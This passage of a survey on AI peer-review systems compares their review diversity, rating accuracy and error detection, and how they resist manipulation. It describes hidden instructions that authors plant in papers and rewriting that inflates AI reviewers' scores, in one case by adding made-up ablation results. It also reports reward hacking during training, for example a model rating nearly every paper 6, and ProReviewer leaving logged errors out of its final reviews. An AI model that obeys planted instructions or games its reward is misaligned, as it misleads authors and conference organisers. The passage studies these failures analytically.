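An average increase of 0.31 could mean a slight rise for every paper or a 3-point rise for one paper in ten. The rating also doesn't show how the written review changes. *ReviewGrounder* reports that, in a test on 500 papers, planted instructions lowered the rubric score of DeepReviewer's reviews from 7.70 to 7.30, so an author who plants them might get worse advice and almost the same rating.

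### Two conditions and a measure of similarity

Conferences can reject a paper for hidden instructions, but they generally let authors use a language model to improve their writing. Baumann and colleagues studied whether such rewriting also raises AI reviewers' scores, and whether AI reviews are too similar. They argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews, and that any system would first have to preserve the diversity of views that peer review brings together and be hard to manipulate into giving higher scores without better science. They don't think meeting both conditions would be enough, because a conference would still have to decide who is responsible for mistakes.

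To test diversity, they used all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, along with labels from Emi's detector, which had classed 21% as fully AI-generated. They also had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers with the same instructions.

A program turned each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording. The similarity of two reviews with embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

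$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a paper with *m* reviews, the within-paper similarity is the average over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{IntraSim} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(r_i,r_j)$$

For example, three reviews with pairwise similarities of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.85 have a within-paper similarity of 0.81. If this figure is very high, a second review adds little to the first. The other measure, across-paper similarity, compares reviews of different papers. A high value suggests that a reviewer makes similar remarks regardless of the paper.

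| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, 60 papers | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Different papers, 60 papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |
| Different papers, all of ICLR 2026 | 0.467 | 0.486 |

The human figure in the last row includes reviews that people wrote with some AI help. In the simulation, the within-paper gap more than doubled when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions in the reviews, so summarizing the same paper doesn't fully explain why the AI reviews were alike.

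Among the real ICLR reviews, the gap was only 0.019. If similarities follow a bell curve, two AI-generated reviews of different papers would be more alike than two other reviews about 58% of the time, and 54% after matching for length, compared with 50% by chance.

The shared instructions probably explain much of the difference between the simulation and the real reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the simulated papers. In a sample of 2,000 real AI-generated reviews, no such phrase appeared in more than 0.8%. Real reviewers presumably used different models and prompts, and some edited the results. A conference that gave every paper the same AI reviewer, as AAAI-26 did, would be closer to the simulation.

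### Whether similar text means similar judgment

Embeddings measure diversity of judgment only indirectly. "The proof is correct" and "The proof is incorrect" use nearly the same words, so they may have similar embeddings even though they are opposite verdicts. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared criticisms directly, without relying on embeddings, with the help of 45 scientists who examined reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. This supports the claim that AI reviewers are more uniform.

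The overlap between an AI and a human reviewer was 5.1%, so replacing one person on a panel with an AI barely reduced the panel's diversity. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel discussed, but only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. Lack of diversity is therefore a stronger objection to all-AI panels than to one AI review alongside several human ones. But if the same AI joins every panel at a conference, problems it tends to miss could go unnoticed in many papers.

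### When agreement is useful

Agreement among reviewers can be useful. If four reviewers find the same broken proof, the area chair has good reason to reject the paper. Some human disagreement is noise, such as when a reviewer misreads a table. The danger is that reviewers may share an error, which averaging their scores doesn't remove.

Suppose that each of *n* reviewers makes errors with variance *s*², and that any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of their average score is

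$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right)$$

With four independent reviewers, this is a quarter of *s*². If ρ is 0.5, it is 0.625 of *s*², and adding more reviewers can't bring it below half of *s*². A panel of AI reviewers could still beat a human panel if each AI made much smaller errors, so diversity matters less as individual accuracy improves.

The ratings from the simulation give a rough idea of what the AI reviewers agreed about. On the 60 papers, GPT-5.1's and Claude's ratings had a correlation of 0.492, while two human reviewers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.137. The correlation with an individual human's rating was 0.260 for GPT-5.1 and 0.119 for Claude. If the two models agreed only about the qualities that human reviewers also agree on, the correlation between them should be about

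$$\frac{0.260 \times 0.119}{0.137} \approx 0.23$$

By this estimate, about half of their agreement comes from something the human reviewers didn't share. It could be a common bias, such as a preference for certain phrasing, or a real merit that most of the humans overlooked. The two can't be distinguished from the ratings alone. With 60 papers, the figure of 0.492 could also be off by about 0.2 either way. In this sample, GPT-5.1 also predicted a human reviewer's rating at least as well as another human's rating did, even though its ratings averaged 7.3 and the humans' averaged 4.3.

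### Which scores predict acceptance

Baumann and colleagues also tested how well human and AI scores predicted ICLR's decisions on the 8,015 papers that had at least one fully AI-generated review and at least one other review. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1. For example, if two accepted papers have scores of 6 and 5, and two rejected papers have scores of 5 and 3, the accepted paper scores higher in three of the four possible pairs and ties in the other, so the AUC is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

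The average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score 0.710. That comparison favors the human reviewers, because averaging more ratings reduces random error, and most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, since ICLR papers had about four reviews each. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores, so the gap shrank from 0.112 to 0.047.

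The remaining gap may have causes other than worse judgment by the AI. Area chairs saw all the ratings before deciding, and may have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-generated. Some reviewers may also have chosen the rating themselves and used AI only for the text. Combining the ratings from human and AI-generated reviews gave an AUC of 0.884 on the larger set, higher than human ratings alone. The ratings in AI-generated reviews therefore either added information about the papers or influenced the decisions.

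### Higher scores for the same research

For the second condition, Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite the 60 papers without new experiments or human checks, a practice they call "paper laundering". AI reviewers then scored the papers an average of 0.45 points higher on the 10-point scale, across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model. Every reviewing model raised more scores than it lowered. The abstracts and introductions also became more alike, as their average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529.

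The rewriting sometimes changed the science. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained an ablation study with made-up numbers, and another a theorem without a proof. Some of the 0.45 increase may therefore be a reward for invented evidence rather than for style, which would be a serious failure in a reviewer. Miyai and colleagues found a similar problem with made-up ablation studies while developing Jr. AI Scientist.

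Some of the increase may also have been deserved. ICLR's reviewers rate presentation, and a clearer paper is easier to check and more useful to readers. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which experts often preferred the revised version of a paper when only its presentation had changed. They distinguish changes that improve a paper or make it easier to assess from changes that only shift the reviewer's judgment.

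Baumann and colleagues reply that the rewriting targeted the AI reviewer's preferences, and that authors remain responsible for text they haven't checked. They report no human ratings of the original and rewritten versions, so it is unclear how much of the 0.45-point increase people would also have given.

Wang and colleagues also report that repeated rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 1.21 points while the evidence stayed the same. Better writing is a less convincing explanation for this result, because the reviewers sometimes softened or dropped their criticism of limitations that were still there.

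The effect isn't reliable, though. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had two models rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 submissions in opposite directions, for example to sound bolder or more cautious about what was new, and had five prompted reviewers rate the results. Low scores tended to rise and high ones to fall. Combining all the changes meant to raise scores raised them substantially when one model did the rewriting, but almost not at all when the other did. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered ratings by 1.36 points but didn't consistently make them less sensitive to wording.

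More cautious wording about novelty lowered ratings by 0.35 points on average, while bolder wording raised them by 0.19. An AI reviewer with this tendency would penalize authors for describing their work modestly, even if nobody tried to manipulate the reviewer.

### Would human reviewers meet the conditions?

Human reviewers pass the diversity test almost by definition, because Baumann and colleagues use human reviews as the standard. It is less clear whether they would pass the test of resistance to gaming, since presentation influences them too. In the ACL 2017 reviews that Kang and colleagues studied, recommendations correlated much more strongly with clarity than with soundness. Groups of researchers have also colluded to review one another's papers favorably.

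Baumann and colleagues answer that human errors are spread across many people, so a trick that works on one reviewer may fail on the next. In contrast, the same rewriting raised scores from several AI models. This is a good reason for more care with AI reviewers, particularly if one model reviews every paper. But people also share some preferences, such as for confident writing, and the experiment had no human reviewers for comparison. It would be more informative to ask whether a particular AI reviewer is easier to manipulate than the panel it would join or replace.

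### What this means for fine-tuned reviewers

Baumann's and Li's teams tested only prompted reviewers. In *ScholarPeer*, Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned reviewers produced less varied reviews than prompted ones, even though they learn from thousands of people who disagree with one another. They had each system review the same paper three times and defined diversity as 1 minus the average similarity of the reviews' embeddings.

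| Reviewer | Review diversity |
|---|---|
| CycleReviewer (8B and 70B) | 0.01 |
| DeepReviewer (7B and 14B) | 0.02 |
| Single prompted models | 0.21–0.25 |
| ScholarPeer | 0.31 |
| Human reviewers | 0.43 |

The training methods may explain some of this. CycleReviewer was trained over many passes on one fixed set of reviews for each paper. Qwen rewrote all the human reviews used to train DeepReviewer, which probably removed much of the variety in their style and emphasis. Comparing whole outputs suggests that running either model again produces almost the same simulated panel, though it doesn't measure disagreement within a panel.

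The scores may exaggerate the uniformity. Goyal and colleagues computed the embeddings with DistilRoBERTa, which accepts only about 512 tokens at a time. DeepReviewer's reviews averaged 2,156 words and begin with a summary of the paper. Unless they split up the reviews, the comparison would have covered mostly summaries, which should be similar for the same paper. Scores from different embedding models also can't be compared directly. Baumann's within-paper similarity of 0.811 for human reviews would be a diversity of 0.19 on this scale, less than half of the 0.43 in the table.

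Another test suggests that DeepReviewer's criticisms vary more than its diversity score implies. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) compared its reviews of original papers with its reviews of copies with harmless edits. The overlap between their assertions averaged only 0.27, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). DeepReviewer may therefore write reviews that an embedding model rates as similar but that raise different points. This variation isn't necessarily useful, because a harmless edit shouldn't change which faults a reviewer finds.

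Fine-tuned reviewers may also be sensitive to presentation, because strong papers tend to be more polished and a model that learns to predict ratings can use polish as a sign of quality. Polish becomes a misleading sign when any author can have a weak paper rewritten automatically. DeepReviewer tends to give ratings near the middle of the scale, which may limit how much a score rises, but half a point can change the recommendation for a borderline paper.

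The weights of CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer are public, so authors can privately score as many versions of a paper as they like and submit the one that scores highest. Weng and colleagues' best-of-100 selection shows how far this can raise a score without changing the reviewer. Repeatable scores make the search easier because authors can attribute any change in the score to their edit.

Keeping a conference's model secret would give only partial protection. Wang and colleagues report that manipulations developed against one AI reviewer can also work on others. Public weights also help people make reviewers more robust. *SafeReview* used DeepReviewer for its defense experiments because it was the only fully open system in the comparison. Training the reviewer against an attacker that kept improving made it more resistant than training it on a fixed set of attacks.

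## From imitating reviews to rewarded and tool-using reviewers, 2025–2026

CycleReviewer, OpenReviewer and DeepReviewer all learned by imitation, so they could learn how to word a criticism without checking anything. DeepReviewer's training texts also include checks of each criticism, but a model can copy the wording of a check without carrying one out.

From 2025, developers tried two ways around this. Some used reinforcement learning, so that the model no longer had one fixed text to copy. Others did no further training and instead wrote software to control the steps of the review, such as which claims the model must check. Wang and colleagues see a broader move from imitating reviewers towards evaluations whose evidence people can inspect.

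### Rewards for sentence types and ratings

In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) rewarded reviews for the types of sentences they contain. A classifier labels each sentence as criticism, praise, suggestion, example or one of four other types, and the reward rises with the share of sentences of each type. One sentence can have several labels. The reward also includes METEOR, a measure of how much the review's wording overlaps with the paper's.

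Taechoyotin and Acuna trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. REMOR-U gives all nine parts of the reward equal weight. For REMOR-H, they estimated the weights from people's votes between pairs of reviews, and METEOR received 8.67 of the 9 points. REMOR-H's reviews became long, repetitive and hard to understand, and Taechoyotin and Acuna attribute this to METEOR. A review that copied out the whole paper would score very well on METEOR.

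Both versions earned more than twice the reward of human reviews, but the developers had trained them to earn high rewards. A comment such as "The results section lacks an important example, and the authors should add one" would probably count as several types, even if the paper has plenty of examples. Taechoyotin and Acuna did not have experts compare the reviews, and they say a blinded evaluation should confirm their findings.

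Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, rewarded accurate ratings. If *s* is the average human rating and *ŝ* the model's, this part of the reward is

$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With σ set to 1 and a human average of 5.5, a rating of 6 gets a reward of 0.88 and a rating of 8 gets 0.04. Most papers in the training data had averages between 5 and 6, so a model could get a high reward by giving nearly every paper a 6. This happened when Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. They avoided it by first fine-tuning the model on part of DeepReview-13K and giving more weight to papers with very high or low ratings.

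Rewarding only the rating and the format did not improve the written reviews. Zeng and colleagues therefore made half of the reward depend on an LLM judge, which compared the model's review with a reference review and gave 1 point if it preferred the model's. A different judge's average grade then rose from 3.99 to 4.18 out of 5 for analytical depth and from 4.18 to 4.52 for correct claims. The second judge assessed qualities similar to those the first had rewarded, so the model may partly have learned to write what LLM judges score highly.

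The ratings improved more clearly. On 472 ICLR 2025 papers, reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings from 0.335 to 0.634. A 7-billion-parameter DeepReviewer reached 0.539. These figures are higher than those in Zhu and colleagues' tests partly because Zeng and colleagues chose papers spread evenly across the rating scale. In an ordinary sample, most papers have similar ratings and are harder to rank.

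### How ProReviewer investigates a paper

ProReviewer combines both approaches. Fang and colleagues designed a step-by-step reviewing process and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to carry it out. The model starts with only the paper's title and table of contents. At each step it either chooses one way to get more text or finishes, and it can also edit a log.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Read a section | Shows the model that section |
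| Look up | Searches the paper for a word or phrase |
| Finish | Ends the review |
| Log | Adds a claim by the authors, a question or a note |
| Update | Changes a claim's status, for example from "to be verified" to "supported" or "weak", or answers a question |
| Outline | Adds a point to the review, with the log entries that support it |

The model's input contains only the log and the last text it requested, so it has to record in the log anything it will need later. The software rejects any strength or weakness that doesn't cite an existing log entry. A typical review takes about 20 steps.

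In one example, ProReviewer reviewed a paper on Surf3R, a system that builds 3D models of scenes from photographs. The abstract claimed that Surf3R could complete a scene in under 10 seconds. ProReviewer logged this as a claim to verify and noted that the abstract didn't mention the hardware. It later searched the paper for "10 seconds", "GPU" and "inference time", but found only the hardware used for training. The final review criticized the missing information and cited the claim and three notes. In the log, ProReviewer had marked the claim "invalid", which was too strong because a claim without supporting details may still be true.

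### Training ProReviewer

No human reviewer had left a record of such steps, so Fang and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, reconstruct them. This teacher model received a paper and a detailed review by a confident human reviewer, then wrote a sequence of actions that would lead to at least the same points. As with DeepReviewer, the teacher was given the conclusions before it wrote the investigation. The resulting training data contains 31,312 steps across 1,485 papers.

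After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, only 29.2% of the model's reviews were complete and in the correct format. Fang and colleagues then used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight reviews of the same paper, and GRPO compares each review's reward *r*<sub>i</sub> with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

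Training makes the actions behind a review more likely if *A*<sub>i</sub> is positive and less likely if it is negative. The rewards came in two phases so that the model learned to produce usable reviews before an LLM judge graded their content.

| Reward | Requirement | Weight in phase 1 | Weight in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | No formatting errors, missing sections or missing evidence, and no finishing before reading all main sections | 1 | 1 |
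| Completeness | A summary, a strength, a weakness and a rating | 1 | 1 |
| Rating | 1 minus a ninth of the distance from the human average | 2 | 1 |
| Content | Technical depth and references to specific parts of the paper, graded by an LLM judge | 0 | 2 |

After both phases, 98.7% of the reviews were valid. Among valid reviews, the average quality score rose from 0.43 to 0.58 out of 1, so the model had learned more than the format.

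A poor review could still earn much of this reward. It needs only one strength and one weakness to get the full completeness score. A reviewer that rated every paper 5 would usually be about a point from the human average and earn roughly 0.9. The software checks that cited log entries exist, but not that they support the criticism. A judge that looks for technical detail might give a high grade to a review that discusses equations and tables at length but misses the paper's most serious fault.

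### How good ProReviewer's reviews are

Fang and colleagues tested ProReviewer on 1,000 papers from ICLR 2026, a year after the papers in its training data. Three LLM judges graded the reviews on how actionable, specific, technically deep and well supported they were. A fifth score measured how close the rating was to the human average. The comparison included prompted reviewers such as TreeReview, which breaks a review into a tree of questions, and version 2 of the AI Scientist. To make the comparison fair, Fang and colleagues retrained CycleReviewer, DeepReviewer and their own version of ReviewRL on ProReviewer's training papers. The third column below averages the four published scores for the written review.

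| System | Model | Written review | Rating | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer, trained | Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| TreeReview, prompted | Qwen3.5-397B | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| ReviewRL, retrained | Qwen3-8B | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| AI Scientist-v2, prompted | Qwen3.5-397B | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| CycleReviewer, retrained | Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| DeepReviewer, retrained | Qwen3-8B | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

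ProReviewer has the highest overall score, but most of its lead over TreeReview comes from the rating score. The rating score is a weak measure of judgment, since giving every paper the conference average would earn about 0.90 if the test papers are typical. The two systems' written reviews score almost the same, which is still impressive for ProReviewer because its model is about a fiftieth the size of TreeReview's.

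The comparison with ReviewRL is more informative about the process because, according to Fang and colleagues, both systems used the same base model, training stages and reward functions. They report that ProReviewer's written reviews scored 0.10 higher. In a separate experiment, replacing the log with free-form reasoning lowered the overall score from 0.57 to 0.35. When they kept the log but had the model write everything in one pass, the score was 0.44.

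Five people with experience of reviewing for AI conferences also compared reviews of 50 papers without knowing which system had written them. They preferred ProReviewer to every other system on actionability, specificity and technical depth, with win rates from 51% to 95%. They slightly preferred TreeReview to ProReviewer, by 49.2% to 46.5%, on how well the reviews supported their claims. CycleReviewer came last on all four qualities. The retrained DeepReviewer did better on actionability than on the other three, perhaps because its training reviews contain many suggestions.

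None of the four questions asked the evaluators whether a criticism was correct. To test this, two expert reviewers checked 120 strengths and weaknesses from 30 of ProReviewer's reviews against the log and the papers. The log supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the cited log entries were faithful to the paper. About one point in six failed at least one of the checks. In one case, ProReviewer had taken a number from the wrong row of a table. Someone still has to follow the citations to catch such mistakes, but that is easier than checking a review with no record of its evidence.

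### The injected-error test

Fang and colleagues also tested whether the systems noticed known mistakes, using 115 papers from the dataset behind *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. The dataset has three faulty versions of each paper. One exaggerates a finding, one changes a result so that it contradicts the conclusion, and one changes the conclusion so that it no longer follows from the result.

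| System | Errors reported |
|---|---|
| ProReviewer (8B) | 27% |
| AI Scientist-v2 (397B) | 21% |
| TreeReview (397B) | 19% |
| ReviewRL, retrained (8B) | 17% |
| AgentReview (397B) | 15% |
| DeepReviewer, retrained (8B) | 5% |
| CycleReviewer, retrained (8B) | 2% |

CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer gave ratings about as close to human ratings as ProReviewer's, but they reported almost none of the errors, which fits the concern about imitation. However, Fang and colleagues had retrained both using a small model, so the original versions might do better.

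ProReviewer's lead over the AI Scientist is less certain. If the 345 faulty papers are treated as independent cases, a gap of 6 percentage points is slightly less than twice its standard error. An LLM judge decided whether each review had reported the error, and in a check against human annotations, 88% of the detections it counted were real. Some of the false detections were general remarks on a related subject.

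To find out why ProReviewer missed errors, Fang and colleagues examined 150 failures, 50 for each type of error. When a result had been changed, the model often relied on the paper's description without checking the number in the table. When a conclusion had been changed, the model had recorded the problem in its log in 44% of the failures, but left it out of the final review and listed other weaknesses instead, such as missing baselines. If that sample is typical, reporting everything in the log would have raised the detection rate for false conclusions from 27% to about 59%.

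The rewards may help explain these omissions. A comment about a missing baseline can receive the same grade for technical depth as one about a false conclusion, and ProReviewer received no reward for putting the most serious problem first. Rewarding the model for finding planted errors would address this more directly, since the developers would know the right answer, but the model might then learn to look mainly for the kinds of error that developers plant.

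### InternReviewer's "objective" reward

In August 2026, Su, Guo and colleagues also tried to avoid LLM judges in training, arguing in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* that such judges give inconsistent verdicts and can be influenced by the order of the reviews. They trained InternReviewer, based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, to search a local index of 593,092 computer science papers before it writes a review. The search covers only papers that appeared at least 120 days before the conference's submission deadline, so the model can't use later work.

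Their reward has four parts:

- **Similarity.** POLAR-7B, a language model trained to compare an answer with a reference answer, scores how closely the review matches a human review of the same paper.
- **Format.** The review must have the required sections and be between 2,000 and 10,000 characters long.
- **Searching.** The model gains a point for a small number of searches, and loses points for doing none or too many.
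- **Citations.** The references must match the citations in the text, and every cited paper must appear in the search results.

"Objective" here means that the reward follows fixed rules and compares the review with a human one, instead of asking a judge which review is better. The rules for citations are objective in the ordinary sense, because a program can check whether the model found a paper. The similarity score still comes from a language model, and it again rewards imitation, so a review that repeats a human reviewer's mistake can score higher than one that corrects it.

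Most of the improvement came from citations. The published averages imply that the total reward rose by about 3.9 points, 3.4 of them from the two citation scores and only 0.3 from greater similarity to human reviews. The base model often cited papers it had not retrieved. Avoiding invented references is valuable, but a model could earn these points by citing real papers that are irrelevant to its criticism.

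People also compared the systems' reviews with human-written ones. They preferred InternReviewer's reviews in 85% of comparisons, its untrained base model's in 80%, and GPT-5.2's in 90%. All the published rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 comparisons per system. If there were 20, people preferred InternReviewer's review in just one more comparison than its base model's.

GPT-5.2 had the highest win rate but the worst search score. Its search score averaged −0.55 because it usually searched more than the rules allowed. A limit on searches keeps training fast and prevents endless searching, but it can also penalize a reviewer for being thorough, for example when it needs several searches to check whether an idea is new.

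### DeepReviewer 2.0 and its export check

*DeepReviewer 2.0* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the DeepReviewer team, instead used a general-purpose model with 196 billion parameters and did not fine-tune it. Despite the name, it is therefore not an updated version of DeepReviewer-14B. Its improvements are meant to come from the reviewing process, as in Goyal and colleagues' ScholarPeer, which also uses prompted models and a literature search.

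DeepReviewer 2.0 first reads a paper without outside sources, builds a ledger of the paper's claims, the evidence for them and the risks, and draws up an agenda of points to verify. For example, if a paper claims to be the first to use a method, the ledger could record that claim and the risk that someone had used the method before. The agenda would then include a search for earlier uses.

The system searches the literature according to this agenda and writes its comments. It links each comment to a place in the paper and includes evidence and a suggested follow-up action. The review can't be exported until it passes a final check for minimum standards of traceability and coverage. Fang and colleagues point out that the agenda stays fixed once written, while ProReviewer can add new questions as it reads. A fixed agenda makes it harder to follow up on a problem that only becomes apparent later.

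A review can also pass the export check without being good. Software can confirm that a comment points to a passage more easily than it can confirm that the passage supports the comment. If the standards require a minimum number of comments, the model might also add trivial ones to its review of a strong paper.

Weng and colleagues tested DeepReviewer 2.0 on 134 submissions to ICLR 2025. It covered 37.26% of major issues, compared with 23.57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Coverage is the share of a set of known or agreed issues that a review raises, so DeepReviewer 2.0 still missed more than 60% of them. In the abstract, they don't define a major issue, explain why they call the measure "strict", or say who decided whether a review had raised an issue.

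If the issues came from the papers' human reviews, a model would earn credit for agreeing with the reviewers but none for finding a serious mistake they had missed. If an LLM judge matched the comments to the issues, it might have accepted comments that were only loosely related, as happened in the test of ProReviewer. The reviews of ICLR 2025 papers had also been public for more than a year, so either model could have seen some of them in training.

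DeepReviewer 2.0 also won 71.63% of blind comparisons with a human review committee, averaged over all the individual comparisons. The abstract doesn't identify the judges here either. In Su and colleagues' study, even an untrained 30-billion-parameter model beat human reviews 80% of the time, so winning such comparisons is weak evidence that a system finds more real faults.

Weng and colleagues present the system as an assistant, not a substitute for human decisions, and acknowledge that it still has gaps, including in checks on ethical issues. The project's software page, *DeepReviewer 2.0* (2026), lists tools for reading and annotating PDFs and for searching for papers. The team has offered a free online version since March 4, 2026. A reviewer who uploaded a confidential submission to it would face the same problem as with a commercial chatbot.

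### Whether fine-tuning is still worth it

The DeepReviewer team got good results without fine-tuning, while Fang and colleagues report that ProReviewer, a trained 8-billion-parameter model, outperformed prompted models many times its size. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Fang and colleagues didn't test the most capable commercial models and so didn't show that ProReviewer would beat them. Their prompted reviewers used Qwen3.5-397B, smaller open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model.

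Fang and colleagues also ran ProReviewer's process on Qwen3.5-397B without training it for the task. This gives the fairest comparison between training a small model and prompting a large one, because both models follow the same steps.

| ProReviewer's process with | Written review | Rating | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
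| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The large untrained model wrote better reviews than the small trained one, by a wider margin than the overall scores suggest. It did worse only on the rating, which was off by about 2.5 points on average. If most of those errors were in the same direction, a conference could reduce them without training the model by adjusting the scale, as Huang and Zhou did with GPT-4o mini.

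The small model could rarely complete the process without the training. Fine-tuning therefore seems most useful for making a cheap model follow a demanding procedure. Fang and colleagues estimate that a review by the trained model costs less than one cent and takes one to two minutes on a single graphics processor. TreeReview with the 397-billion-parameter model costs about 50 cents per paper. The small model can also run locally, which keeps the paper confidential.

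Fang and colleagues didn't report how the untrained 397-billion-parameter version of ProReviewer did on the injected-error test, so it is unclear how much of the 27% came from training and how much from the process. They also didn't train the larger model, which might have combined the advantages of both versions.

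## Outside tests of the fine-tuned reviewers, 2026

Developers of fine-tuned reviewers usually compared them with the general-purpose models available at the time. By 2026, other teams were running their own tests of CycleReviewer, DeepReviewer and OpenReviewer alongside much newer models. Several of these teams were also promoting a rival system, so their results for that system call for more caution than their results for the others.

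### Review quality against newer models

Goyal and colleagues at Google compared their system ScholarPeer with other reviewers on 1,786 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2025. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web search, read each paper with two anonymous reviews in random order and chose the better review. It also scored each system's reviews from 1 to 10, where 5 means about as good as the strongest points made by any of the paper's human reviewers.

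| Opponent | ScholarPeer's wins / losses, overall (%) | Wins / losses, technical accuracy (%) | Opponent's score | Opponent's rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer-70B | 99.4 / 0.4 | 98.5 / 1.2 | 1.95 | 0.28 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 90.5 / 8.8 | 77.3 / 12.7 | 3.89 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 74.1 / 24.5 | 42.9 / 26.4 | 4.52 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 73.0 / 26.1 | 40.2 / 33.0 | 4.50 | 0.37 |

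ScholarPeer beat DeepReviewer more often than it beat a single prompted Claude, which suggests that Claude would usually beat DeepReviewer. If each system has a fixed strength, the odds can be combined. ScholarPeer's odds of winning were 10.3 to 1 against DeepReviewer and 3.0 to 1 against Claude, so Claude's odds against DeepReviewer would be

$$\frac{90.5/8.8}{74.1/24.5} \approx 3.4$$

That is a win rate of about 77%, excluding ties. The same calculation gives Claude a win rate of about 99% against CycleReviewer-70B. Real preferences might not follow this rule, because ScholarPeer may be especially good at what DeepReviewer does badly. But Claude also led on the separate scores, 4.52 to 3.89. In its makers' own comparisons, DeepReviewer had clearly beaten the prompted models of early 2025.

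Claude was judging its own reviews, but that probably doesn't explain the result, since the calculation gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a similar win rate of 79% against DeepReviewer. When Goyal and colleagues ran ScholarPeer on Claude with Gemini as the judge, it still won 90.2% of its comparisons with DeepReviewer. Length doesn't explain the result either, because ScholarPeer's reviews averaged 597 words, far fewer than DeepReviewer's. However, some of these papers' public reviews could have been in Claude's and Gemini's training data.

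ScholarPeer's lead is less certain, because its developers chose the criteria and a judge that can search the web may favor a system built to search for missing comparisons. Blinded experts also preferred ScholarPeer, but they compared it with each of five other systems on only 20 papers.

According to the judge's written reasons, DeepReviewer's reviews often described parameters as missing from papers that included them. This fault could come from training on reviews written before the authors revised their papers.

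DeepReviewer did better on ratings than on written reviews. Its rank correlation with human ratings was slightly higher than Claude's and about the same as Gemini's. Fine-tuning on reviews therefore still seems to help a small model rank ICLR papers about as well as a much newer general-purpose model.

### Checklists for each paper

*ReviewGrounder* graded reviews against a checklist for each paper instead of comparing them in pairs. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote each checklist from the paper and its human reviews, then graded the generated reviews on eight qualities. Seven earn up to 2 points each, and the eighth deducts up to 2 for false or contradictory claims, so the maximum is 14.

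| Reviewer | Total | Criticism backed by evidence | Penalty for false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own system | 10.77 | 1.48 | −0.12 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 7.90 | 0.35 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 7.80 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 7.66 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 4.58 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| CycleReviewer-70B | 3.52 | 0.01 | −0.64 |

DeepReviewer backed up its criticism moderately better than the prompted models did, but its total score was about the same as Qwen3-32B's, which had not been specially trained for reviewing. CycleReviewer scored below all the prompted models in the table and made the most false claims. The test papers came from DeepReview-13K, so some of them may have been in DeepReviewer's training data, which would inflate its score.

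The winning system also depends partly on fine-tuning. A 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model, trained on part of DeepReview-13K, writes the first draft. GPT-OSS-120B then searches the literature, checks the method and results against the paper, and rewrites the draft. Using a drafter half the size lowered the total only to 10.59. Keeping the larger drafter but replacing GPT-OSS-120B with an 8-billion-parameter model lowered it to 6.59, below DeepReviewer's score.

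Most of the gain therefore came from the large general-purpose model. That model had an advantage in this test because it also wrote the checklists and did the grading. Every version in the ablation study kept a fine-tuned drafter, so it is unclear whether the system needs one.

### Whether the criticisms are correct

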